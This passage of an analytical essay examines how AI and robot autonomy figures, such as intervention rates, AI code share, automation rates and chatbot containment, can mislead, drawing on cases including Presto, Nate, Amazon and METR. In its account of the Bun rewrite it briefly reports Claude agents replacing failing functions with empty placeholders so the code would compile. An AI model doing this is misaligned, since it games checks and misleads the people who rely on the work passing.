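The follow-up also counted the agent's actions per user message, which averaged around 10. Users whom the classifier rated as novices at the task got about five actions per message, and experts got about 12. An agent can thus appear more than twice as autonomous when its user knows the subject. Part of this gap comes from the kinds of work experts bring. With the type and value of the work, the model and several other factors held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions, or about 41 percent more from bottom to top (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

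Both Anthropic studies of Claude Code cover only interactive use, in which a person starts the session and can reply. Runs that a script starts, with nobody at the keyboard, are a substantial share of activity, according to the follow-up. The agent is most likely to work alone in these runs, so the published turn lengths and interruption rates may be a poor guide to them.

Jellyfish Research put the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. This doesn't show that autonomy doubled, because Jellyfish studied different users, with newer models, and counted time differently. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so the shortest possible turn lasts one minute, which is also the median it reports. Jellyfish also labels the 94 minutes as the length of a session, although its formula is for turns.

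Jellyfish measures supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person is involved. It classes 30 percent or less as low, a group that includes 83 percent of the longest turns but only 9 percent of ordinary ones. Much of this difference comes from dividing by the turn's length. Five minutes of a person's attention is 63 percent of an eight-minute turn, which Jellyfish would call high supervision, but under 6 percent of a 90-minute turn. Jellyfish also can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context, so its data wouldn't show whether Anthropic's experienced users really interrupt more.

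Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, points out that Anthropic has measures nobody else has, because it sees all of Claude Code's usage data. To test Anthropic's interpretation, outsiders would need at least the counts behind each percentage.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Some autonomy claims give the number of people involved instead of the number of interventions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

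The engineer was Jarred Sumner himself, who had created Bun and now works for Anthropic. His account is unusually specific about what he did.

| Stage | Sumner's part |
|---|---|
| Planning | About three hours of discussion with Claude on how to translate the code, then reading the resulting guides |
| Trial | Testing the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest |
| Conversion | Reading outputs for most of the 11 days and having Claude change its instructions when something went wrong |
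| Acceptance | Checking that the tests really ran, trying out commands, reading much of the code beside the original, and merging it |

Sumner can't have closely read all 1,009,272 lines that the conversion added, because reading them in 11 days, at 12 hours a day, would mean getting through more than two lines a second. He supervised the process instead. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, and Bun's existing tests, with over a million checks, showed whether the new program behaved like the old one.

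This makes Sumner's interventions hard to count. Early on, the agents kept disrupting one another's work with commands that hid or discarded unsaved changes, so he had Claude ban such commands in the instructions. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty placeholders, and he added a rule that reviewers must reject long excuses for workarounds. Each of these would be one intervention in a log but changed the behaviour of dozens of agents for the rest of the project. Dividing the interventions by a million lines of code would give a rate close to zero, which wouldn't show how much depended on them.

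The phrase "one engineer" also leaves out Sumner's experience. He had written the first version of Bun, and he had previously translated part of another program by hand, which taught him to convert everything at once. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The engineering he praises, such as the trial runs and the adversarial reviews, is mostly human preparation and supervision. The tests were also preparation, and other people could not get the same result in 11 days without similar ones.

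GitHub made a similar claim when promoting the software that runs its Copilot agent, crediting "just one engineer and a team of agents" with 800,000 lines of code. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the work, but teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect the software to other programming languages.

The number of engineers doesn't give the amount of labour either, even when multiplied by the length of the project. The project took about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that it took roughly three weeks of his own time and about $120,000 in model usage. That estimate doesn't include his teammates' hours.

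InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team divided the work into 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting them). That averages 6,250 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. To compare GitHub's supervision with Sumner's, we would need to know how many hours everyone spent and how much of the code they read.

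Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents, and Sumner thinks his would have taken three engineers about a year. But in both projects, the agents had an existing program to copy. Engineer's Codex points out that this program serves as the specification, and that people would have to decide much more along the way in a new product.

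### The share of code written by AI

Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. The calculation is usually some version of:

AI share = lines written by AI ÷ all new lines

The AI share measures who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do. One programmer might dictate a program function by function, with 100 messages and a correction after each. Another might type one sentence and accept whatever comes back. If neither writes any code by hand, the AI share is 100 percent for both. A third programmer who also types one sentence, then fixes a tenth of the lines by hand, gets 90 percent, so appears to rely on AI less than the programmer who sent 100 messages.

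Cloudflare's description of how it rebuilt Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, has the same limitation. In Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare says that "no [human] hands have been on the keyboard". Somebody presumably typed the instructions, so the claim is only about who wrote the code, and it would be equally true if people had directed every step. In Anthropic's follow-up, the typical user leaves most decisions about the code to Claude but still makes most of the decisions about what to build.

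The AI's share can also rise because it writes longer code. If people and the AI each write 1,000 lines, the AI's share is 50 percent. If the AI takes 4,000 lines to do the same job, its share is 80 percent, though it has done no more of the work and people have given it no more freedom. The measure counts only added code, so it would hardly reflect the work of a system like Uber's, which removed over a million lines.

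## Human checking and repair behind commercial automation rates

Many commercial automation rates leave out some of the human work involved. They give the share of orders, purchases or customer chats that software handled, and the company chooses when to stop counting, such as when a chat ends or a program passes its tests. If people start work after that point, or do work the definition doesn't cover, their work doesn't lower the rate. For example, a company can calculate the share of its code that AI wrote as soon as the code exists, so the figure excludes the hours people spend correcting that code the following week.

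### Drive-through orders that people typed

Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-throughs. Between November 2021 and January 2023, the company told investors that the system achieved "automated order completion" or "non-intervention" rates of 95 percent or more. It also claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found these claims false or misleading (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025).

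Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. It didn't count entries by the agents it employed elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines and India. When a customer spoke, software turned the speech into text. An agent read the text and entered the order, and the software then read a confirmation aloud. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, which restaurants used from September 2022, an agent entered every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, agents entered about 70 percent of orders.

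A restaurant owner can learn from Presto's rate how often the kitchen staff have to put on a headset. But an investor needs to know how many human agents Presto has to pay, because their cost grows with the number of orders. One analyst who covered the shares had assumed that the rates counted any human help as intervention.

In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because the term implied that nobody was supervising. Another objected in January 2023 that Presto was quoting investors a figure above 95 percent while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe the speech. A rate that counts whole orders doesn't measure how people and software divide the work within each one.

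According to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, Presto was still claiming in August 2023 that its system took over 95 percent of orders "without any human intervention". In November, after learning of the SEC's investigation, the company disclosed that over 70 percent of orders needed a human agent. In December it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that agents handled every order at most of the others. It also reported an average non-intervention rate of 85 percent for its own technology, which still counted only interventions by restaurant staff.

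Presto said the agents ensured the accuracy it wanted. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but, after considering its finances, imposed no fine.

Presto later announced a version called Pure AI, which passes orders it can't handle straight to the restaurant's staff. The company expected the staff to have less to do as a result. But its old measure could have fallen even as the software did more, as these invented numbers show:

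| Per 100 orders | With off-site agents | Without off-site agents |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that agents enter | 100 | 0 |
| Orders in which restaurant staff step in | 5 | 20 |
| Non-intervention rate by Presto's definition | 95% | 80% |
| Orders completed with no human help | 0 | 80 |

### Nate's success rate

Nate was a shopping app marketed as able to complete the checkout on any retailer's website after one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors it could "transact online without human intervention". In April 2025, US prosecutors charged him with fraud. The US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

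The SEC's parallel civil complaint (2025) describes a February 2020 exchange in which an investor's employee asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that "if you look at the automation piece only", success ranged from 93 to 97 percent. He also excluded problems such as failed credit cards and out-of-stock items. For the company's target customers, he put success above 99 percent. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time.

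The answer's success rate for "the automation piece" could cover only the purchases the software attempted. Suppose an app receives 1,000 orders, sends 20 to its software and 980 to contractors, and the software completes 19. The software's success rate is 95 percent, but it automates only 1.9 percent of orders. The investor's employee had asked for something closer to the second number. Reading the answer this way would not rebut the charges, though, because the government alleges that Nate had no working AI whose success it could have measured.

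The result of a test purchase would not have revealed the contractors, because the shopper gets the same shoes either way. A slow order might have revealed them, because Saniger had told another investor that orders took ten seconds on average, and typing in an address and card number by hand takes longer. But the SEC alleges that he had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' later orders promptly.

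According to the Justice Department, Saniger told investors that the AI failed only in certain "edge cases". The phrase implies that failures are rare but doesn't specify a rate. If it means any order the software can't complete, it would cover all orders when the software can't complete any.

According to the SEC, Nate automated a significant share of purchases from autumn 2021, using bots that worked only on websites they had been trained for. This would have raised its automation rate without making the claim about AI any truer, because an automation rate measures how often the software works without people, not how sophisticated it is.

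### How far the law reaches

The SEC found that Presto had broken a rule that can be broken through negligence alone, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors. A company can therefore break the law with a number that is correct under its own definition, if investors will naturally read it another way. The complaint against Saniger, by contrast, alleges that he knew his statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Publishing a definition would have made Presto's rates much less misleading, but it couldn't have made a success rate true for software that didn't work.

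*The First Real Test*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes Saniger's as the first case over AI claims to proceed towards trial instead of settling. Companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny the findings, so courts have had little chance to decide how misleading an automation claim must be to be unlawful. As of mid-2026, the criminal case was scheduled for pretrial motions in September and a status conference on November 5.

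Several other cases in the review are about whether a technology existed or worked at all, rather than how much people helped it. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 after claiming AI abilities that the SEC found they didn't have. The vehicle maker Nikola, which settled for $125 million in 2021, had released a staged video in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road but was rolling downhill.

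### What reviewers did for Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods off the shelves and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and sensors track what shoppers take, and they receive a receipt afterwards. People in India reviewed videos of shoppers, but there is disagreement over whether these reviewers were helping to complete sales or training the software.

The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* recounts the publication's earlier reporting that, as of mid-2022, over 1,000 people in India labelled images and videos to train the system and double-checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of people but acknowledged both kinds of work. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* repeats the most widely quoted figure from that reporting, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20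 to 50.

The figure spread in April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its American grocery stores. According to some accounts, remote cashiers watched shoppers on video. Amazon (2024) denied that the system relied on people "watching from afar" and said that its staff labelled data but did not watch live video to generate receipts. A spokesman quoted by Entrepreneur said that employees looked into "a small minority" of visits, when the technology couldn't determine what a shopper had taken.

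Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said staff check a small sample of sessions, including those in which the software has little confidence, before the customer gets a receipt. Staff had also labelled a significant portion of the early sessions in large stores, but not while the receipts were being generated. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high and wouldn't disclose what share of receipts people review.

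The denial and the reports are more compatible than the headlines suggested. Since the receipt comes after the shopper has left, a reviewer can check a recording and correct the bill without watching live video. That check is an intervention because it can change the outcome of the sale. Labelling the same recording a week later counts as preparation, because it can't change that sale, though it may help the software with later sales.

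The same amount of reviewing can thus be consistent with very different automation rates. If 650 of the 700 reviews were for training and the other 50 were checks on separate sales, people intervened in 5 percent of sales, but if those numbers were reversed, they intervened in 65 percent. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) also describes the workers as both labellers and backup reviewers, but nobody outside Amazon can tell which rate is right without the company's breakdown.

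Kumar's explanation is plausible, since software that recognises products needs many labelled examples. But the training may have to be repeated. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to the grocery stores' layouts and product range would have required significant retraining. A shop that rearranges its shelves every season may therefore need more human labelling each time, even if nobody checks or corrects its receipts.

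Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh stores, though it reports that the technology now operates in over 360 locations run by other companies.

### Customers who leave the chat

Companies that use chatbots for customer service commonly report a containment, deflection or resolution rate. Containment usually means the share of conversations that end without a human agent joining. Deflection refers to contacts that would otherwise have reached staff. Resolution ought to mean that the customer's problem is solved, but a company may infer this from the customer's silence. Some companies use the three terms interchangeably.

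Suppose 100 customers open a chat and 60 never reach a person there. Fifteen of those 60 give up without an answer, another 10 phone the company later, and the other 35 get what they need.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No person joined the chat | 60 | 60% |
| No person joined, and the customer didn't telephone later | 50 | 50% |
| No person joined, and the customer got what they needed | 35 | 35% |

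All three rates describe the same chats. The first can come straight from the chat software, whose record ends when the customer closes the window. For the second, the company has to match its chats with its telephone calls, which is difficult if customers ring from an unknown number. It also has to decide how long after a chat to keep looking for a call. If it allows one day and most of the ten customers call after three days, it will get a rate close to 60 percent.

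The third rate is harder to calculate because satisfied and frustrated customers may both leave without saying whether the answer helped. The company could ask them, but many won't reply. If 20 of the 35 confirm that the answer helped and the company counts only those, the rate falls to 20 percent, although the chatbot helped more people than that.

The rate also depends on which chats the company includes in the denominator. If it treats the 15 who gave up as abandoned chats and excludes them, its strictest rate rises from 35 percent to 41 percent (35 ÷ 85), and its loosest falls from 60 percent to 53 percent (45 ÷ 85).

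A deflection rate also depends on what customers would have done without the chatbot, so none of these calculations gives one. Staff dealt with 50 of the 100 customers, 40 in the chat and 10 by telephone. If all 100 would otherwise have contacted staff, the chatbot deflected half of them. If 20 asked only because the chat window was there, staff would have had 80 contacts without the chatbot, and the reduction to 50 is 37.5 percent.

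The middle row of the table is the most useful for staffing, since half the customers still needed a person. The bottom row matters most to the customers. The 15 who gave up took up none of the staff's time, so a company could raise its containment rate by hiding the button for reaching a human. If a supplier charges a dollar for each resolution, these 100 chats cost either $60 or $35, depending on the definition used.

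### Code that passes its tests

Benchmarks for coding agents often stop at a similar point, before human review. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix a real fault in an open-source program, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. In an actual project, a maintainer (a person responsible for the program) would then read the change and decide whether to merge it into the program.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic grader. On average, the share they would merge was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the grader.

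Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review solutions written by people, then divided the agents' acceptance rate by the human rate. If maintainers accepted 80 percent of the human solutions and 40 percent of the agents', for example, the agents' adjusted rate would be 50 percent. Strict reviewing therefore doesn't fully explain the gap in METR's results.

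Some rejections were for untidy code, but others were for changes that broke something else or didn't fix the fault. An automatic test can miss a new break or a failed fix if nobody has written a check for it.

Two of METR's choices affected the result in opposite directions. Before the review, its staff manually removed the agents' stray debugging files, because nobody had told the agents to clean up. This was fair to the agents, but a maintainer might otherwise have had to do or request that small piece of rework. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. If the tests wrongly failed some good changes, the agents did better than the study suggests. METR considers this unlikely to matter much, since people had already screened the benchmark for such tests.

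The study is already dated because its agents come from mid-2024 to late 2025. A few weeks before it appeared, OpenAI had concluded that problems with the benchmark limited its use for measuring progress at the frontier, according to Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Newer agents probably write code that maintainers would accept more often, but their test scores may overstate the improvement. The Decoder reports that in METR's data, maintainer acceptance improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, although the evidence for this trend is weaker. Epoch AI's later trial on its own staff's work also suggests that a gap remains for newer models, though the trial covered more than code.

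METR's *Research Update* (2025), an older and smaller study, estimated the repair time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff examined 15 of its attempts by hand and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each one.

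The grader records none of this time. Suppose an agent produces 100 changes that pass their tests, and 50 are good enough to merge. The maintainers don't know which 50, so they have to read all of them, at perhaps ten minutes each. If the 42-minute estimate applies to the rest, the human work comes to:

100 × 10 minutes + 50 × 42 minutes = 3,100 minutes ≈ 52 hours

If a programmer would have needed an hour for each change, the agent has saved about 48 of 100 hours. That is a large saving, but someone who saw only the test results would think the agent had done the whole job. The repair estimate is based on an early-2025 model and may be too high for current ones. Even if no changes needed repair, reading them would take nearly 17 hours.

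METR doesn't regard the rejections as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents, like those in the Remote Labor Index, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. If they could revise it, a two-line comment might replace 42 minutes of repair, but the maintainer would still have to find the fault and write the comment.

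## How one log yields very different figures

METR estimated how long repairs take, and California counted takeovers. Neither recorded both, so we can't tell from their figures which omission matters more. An invented log can include every kind of help.

Suppose ten robots deliver groceries along a city's pavements. Each robot runs for 50 hours, for a total of 500 robot-hours, and together they make 2,000 deliveries of about 15 minutes each. Remote operators take over 4 times for safety, for instance to stop a robot rolling into traffic, and 36 times for other reasons, such as steering around a bin. Workers go out 20 times to recover a stuck robot. The robots also send 400 requests for advice. Operators answer 160, and the robots resolve the other 240 before anyone replies. Staff correct 100 deliveries afterwards, perhaps by replacing a missing item. Each of these events concerns a different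 delivery.

| Events counted | Total | Hours between events | Deliveries without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant takeovers only | 4 | 125 | 99.8% |
| Plus other takeovers | 40 | 12.5 | 98% |
| Plus on-site recoveries | 60 | 8.3 | 97% |
| Plus answered requests | 220 | 2.3 | 89% |
| Plus requests resolved before an answer | 460 | 1.1 | 77% |

The hours fall by a factor of 15 over the first three rows, while the percentage hardly changes. A company can publish the percentage to look steady or the hours to look much better than last year.

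Nobody changed what the robots did in the 240 cases in the last row, so those cases are not interventions. Corrections happen after the run, so they don't belong in the hours column, but they matter to someone asking how many deliveries needed no help. If takeovers, recoveries, answered advice and corrections all count as help, 320 deliveries had help and the other 84 percent had none.

NVIDIA's marketing page *Robotics and Edge AI* gives a delivery completion rate of 99.8 percent for Serve Robotics' robots. This rate doesn't measure how often the robots worked without human intervention, because a delivery would count as complete even if an operator steered the robot all the way to the door.

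### Minutes of help and hours of standby

Now suppose a takeover occupies someone for 5 minutes, an answer for half a minute, a recovery for 30 minutes and a correction for 3 minutes.

40 × 5 + 160 × 0.5 + 20 × 30 + 100 × 3 = 1,180 minutes

1,180 minutes ÷ 500 robot-hours ≈ 2.4 minutes per robot-hour

Of the 320 events, 6 percent are recoveries and half are answers, but recoveries take up half of the time and answers take up 7 percent.

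The company also has to pay operators while they wait. If two operators are on duty for 50 hours each, it pays for 6,000 minutes, or 12 minutes per robot-hour. They spend 280 of those minutes, less than 5 percent, on takeovers and answers. If other staff do the recoveries and corrections, total paid time rises to 13.8 minutes per robot-hour.

Better robots would therefore not save much by themselves. Even if the fleet never needed another takeover or answer, the company would pay the same wages as long as both operators stayed on duty. Taking one operator off duty would save 6 minutes of operator time per robot-hour, more than twice the total time people spend helping.

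A real fleet in Seoul seems to have made most of its savings this way. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 of the Baemin food-delivery service's robots, up from two or three at first. If operators do oversee that many, paid operator time has fallen from 20 to 30 minutes per robot-hour to 3 or less. Remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level.

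The company attributes the fall in interventions to a new monitoring system, which calls an operator only when a robot needs one. Operators used to watch every robot continuously. An operator who isn't watching can't step in early, so the count could have fallen even if the robots had not improved.

Operators also differ in how soon they step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes novices who waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, and an experienced participant who took over because the robot's route was inefficient. Another participant gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. If half of all stuck robots free themselves within 20 seconds, an operator who waits that long will log half as many takeovers as one who acts at once.

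Even 13.8 minutes per robot-hour leaves out preparation. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economic cost of delivery robots, reproduces one company's account of how its employees clean the robots every morning, do maintenance and run diagnostic tests. Shop staff then load the robots. In one district of Seoul, according to *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), an employee of the robot company moved the food to an outdoor robot, which handled the final leg. If the outdoor robot needed no help on that leg, its record would show no interventions, even though it depended on a person for every delivery.

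### Miles, hours or deliveries

The headline of Lee's article gives 99.2 percent as a share of journeys, but the text gives it as a share of the distance travelled. These two shares could differ widely. The robots cover about 7,000 km a month, so people help over roughly 56 km. Suppose an average journey is 2 km long and each intervention lasts for 50 metres. Then there are 1,120 interventions in 3,500 journeys. If no journey has more than one, only 68 percent of journeys are completed without help. If each intervention lasts for 500 metres, about 97 percent are.

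Measuring autonomy by distance can also give a different figure from measuring it by time. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), a study of a four-legged robot that maps trees, found that the robot was autonomous for about 90 percent of the time but only a little over 80 percent of the distance, probably because it moved faster when a person was steering.

Autonomy can also be measured as the share of the map that robots can navigate without help, which can differ from the share of deliveries they complete without help. CostNav bases its rate of remote assistance on the company's estimate that its robots can navigate "over 80% of their environment" autonomously. If the rest includes a road crossing on every route, the robots will need help on every delivery.

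Easy routes improve any of these rates. Suppose the invented fleet spends half its hours on a quiet campus, with 4 of the 40 takeovers, and half in the city centre, with the other 36. It averages 62.5 hours between takeovers on the campus and 6.9 in the centre. If the company moves robots so that 90 percent of the hours are on the campus, the fleet's average rises from 12.5 hours to about 35, even though the robots themselves have not improved.

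#### Hours in which little happens

Idle time can have an even larger effect. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024), in *AutoInspect*, describe software that lets a four-legged robot inspect industrial sites. In 2024 they left a robot in the hall of the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, for 35 days. People intervened 16 times, but the team classed 10 of the interventions as minor, such as ordering an extra mission, and left them out:

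840 hours ÷ 6 = 140 hours between interventions

The robot went out twice a day for about 20 minutes and spent only 19.5 hours on missions. Dividing those hours by the same six interventions gives 3.25 hours per intervention.

Using calendar time has some justification here, because five of the six interventions followed a bug that had little to do with how long the robot had been walking. The bug could shut down the software when operators reconnected to it, so the number of reconnections might be the best measure of exposure to that fault. But a buyer who wants the robot to patrol all day should not expect 140 hours without trouble.

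Measuring reliability by calendar time can also make a robot's improvement look smaller. At an earlier test site, the robot had 13 hours of missions and 13 interventions that were not minor, or one per mission-hour. Staniaszek and colleagues put the mean calendar time between interventions there at 78 hours (49 days divided by 13 would be about 90). By their figures, the system became 1.8 times as reliable between the two sites, but per hour of missions it became more than three times as reliable.

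The same question arises for whole fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that learn from their pooled attempts. On average, 65 were moving at a time, not counting the lunch break. A rate based on all 96 would therefore include 48 percent more robot-hours than one based only on the moving robots. Serve Robotics told investors that its robots provided 6,676 "daily supply hours" in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 for each active robot. That figure is useful for judging delivery capacity, but dividing interventions by it could make the intervention rate look low if the robots spend much of that time waiting for orders. The company warns that other firms' metrics with similar names may not be comparable.

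Waiting for rescue should not count as exposure either. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019), a paper about computer failures, points out that if the clock keeps running during repairs, a system can lower its failure rate by recovering more slowly as well as by failing less often. In the invented log, the 20 recoveries take 10 of the 500 hours. If each took five hours, the robots would need 590 hours to do the same work, and the time between recoveries would rise from 25 hours to 29.5.

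#### Long tasks and short ones

A rate per task depends on how long the tasks are. If help is equally likely at any moment and comes every m hours on average, the chance of finishing a task of t hours without any is:

e^(−t/m)

With the 2.3 hours from the fourth row of the table, a 15-minute delivery has about a 90 percent chance of needing no help, a one-hour delivery 64 percent, and a four-hour delivery 17 percent. A company can therefore raise its share of unassisted tasks by splitting long tasks into short ones.

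Rates per mile, per hour and per delivery can rank two systems differently. For example, two hypothetical robots might each have ten interventions. Robot A makes short deliveries on crowded pavements, and robot B makes long ones on open paths.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles between interventions | 200 ÷ 10 = 20 | 320 ÷ 10 = 32 | B |
| Driving hours between interventions | 100 ÷ 10 = 10 | 80 ÷ 10 = 8 | A |
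| Deliveries between interventions | 400 ÷ 10 = 40 | 160 ÷ 10 = 16 | A |

If B also spent 50 hours switched on and waiting, and its maker counted those hours, B would have 13 hours between interventions and overtake A on the second row.

Speed has a similar effect in published tests. *Habilis-β* (2026) compares a robot-control model from Tommoro Robotics with a rival, π0.5. In simulation, the new model ran for 39.2 seconds between interventions, less than a third longer than π0.5's 30.5. But it also completed 572.6 tasks an hour against 120.5, which works out to about 6.2 tasks per intervention for the new model and 1.0 for π0.5. On a real humanoid robot handling goods, the new model ran three times as long between interventions and completed about nineteen times as many tasks per intervention. In that test, π0.5 needed help about four times for every task it completed.

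I would use the rate per task for a warehouse that needs a fixed number of parcels moved. The rate per hour is better for deciding how many robots one person can look after.

### What four events can support

The most flattering figure in the invented log, 125 hours, is also the least certain, because it rests on four events. If takeovers happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) gives the usual 95 percent limits for the expected number when somebody has observed r events. They use quantiles of the chi-square distribution, available in any statistics program:

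lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2r)

upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2r + 2)

For r = 4, the limits are 1.09 and 10.24 events. Dividing 500 hours by each gives a range of roughly 49 to 459 hours between safety-relevant takeovers. The same method gives a far narrower range for all 40 takeovers, 9.2 to 17.5 hours.

Simpler methods can fail badly with so few events. A common shortcut takes the count plus or minus about twice its square root. For four events, this gives a range of 63 to 6,250 hours. For three, the lower limit on the count is below zero. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) warns of such negative limits and uses a method designed for rare events.

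Small counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Suppose a second fleet had two safety-relevant takeovers in 500 hours. It could advertise 250 hours per takeover, twice the first fleet's figure. But two equally good fleets with six takeovers between them would split them 4–2 or more unevenly about 69 percent of the time.

With no events at all, we can calculate only a lower limit. If a fleet runs for 200 hours without an intervention, the 95 percent limit is the value of m for which such a quiet spell would have a 5 percent chance:

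e^(−200/m) = 0.05, so m = 200 ÷ 3.0 ≈ 67 hours

The record supports a claim of about 67 hours or more between interventions, a third of the time observed.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim Tesla made on an earnings call in July 2026. Taken at face value, the figures support a rate of no more than about one notable incident per 127,000 miles. They set no upper limit on the rate of interventions, because a remote operator could have helped every mile without a notable incident. The incident rate also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

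A single event increases the evidence a company needs. To support a claim of 125 hours between takeovers at 95 percent confidence, a fleet needs about 374 hours with no takeovers, or about 593 hours with one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) analyzes the same problem for fatal crashes, and lets engineers include how confident they already are, from other evidence, that the car meets its safety goal. As the claim approaches that goal, the miles needed grow without limit, but the extra miles needed after one fatality stay bounded.

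#### When the limits are too narrow

All these limits assume that interventions are independent, but real ones often come in groups. Staniaszek and colleagues saw clusters at their first site and suspected that configuration or hardware problems were causing repeated failures. If the invented fleet's four takeovers all happened at one badly mapped crossing on one afternoon, they are closer to one event than four, and the true range is wider than 49 to 459 hours.

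Robots in the same fleet can also differ, so a fleet average may not describe any individual robot. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs. The fleet's 30 faults occurred on 22 of its 96 robots. If the faults had been scattered at random, they would have hit about 26 robots, so they were somewhat concentrated.

The calculation for zero events also requires that nobody chose the period after seeing the results, which is one reason it mattered who decided when Figure's livestream would end. If 40 takeovers fall at random over 500 hours, the average gap between them is 12.5 hours, but the longest gap will be about 52 hours on average. A company could truthfully announce "two days without a takeover" by reporting only the longest gap.

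A confidence interval also doesn't account for events that nobody counted. If a company's rules drop nine out of ten takeovers at random, as a filter like the one in California's old disengagement reports might, the takeovers that remain still follow a Poisson distribution. An interval calculated from them will look normal but be off by a factor of ten as a range for all takeovers.

### Published formulas

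*Habilis-β* uses the simplest formula, mean time between interventions. It counts an intervention when a robot exceeds the time limit for a task or when an operator stops a real robot. In simulation, the researchers therefore count "interventions" with no person involved. The rule is consistent, but it measures how often a robot would need help rather than how often it got help.

Other formulas use a log that marks each moment h = 1 if a person is intervening and h = 0 if not. *I3L* (2026), which describes a way to train mobile robots with human corrections, uses such marks to calculate the number of takeovers, their duration and their share of the run. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, averages this share over runs to give a general intervention rate.

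| Formula | Used by | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Running time ÷ interventions | *Habilis-β* | How long the help took and how much work the robot did |
| Number of times h changes from 0 to 1 | *I3L* | How long each takeover lasted |
| Share of each run with h = 1, averaged over runs | Kim and colleagues | How often people stepped in, and how long each run was |
| All moments with h = 1 ÷ all moments in all runs | *I3L* | Whether the help was spread out or all in one run |
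| Number of runs in which h is always 0 | *I3L* | How many runs there were, and how much help the others needed |

The third and fourth formulas look almost identical but can give very different results. Suppose a person helps for 5 minutes of a 10-minute run and not at all in a 90-minute run. The average share is 25 percent (the average of 50 and 0 percent), while the pooled share is 5 percent (5 of 100 minutes). The average share suits someone interested in a typical run, while the pooled share suits someone paying by the minute.

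In the invented log, takeovers occupy 200 of 30,000 robot-minutes, so the robots control themselves 99.3 percent of the time by the fourth formula, even if the company counts every takeover. That sounds better than 98 percent of deliveries without a takeover, and much better than the 12.5-hour figure.

None of the five formulas includes standby, preparation or later correction. Someone also has to decide what h = 1 means before using them. For example, *I3L* filters its annotated takeovers before counting them, so its counts depend on the filter as well as the formula.

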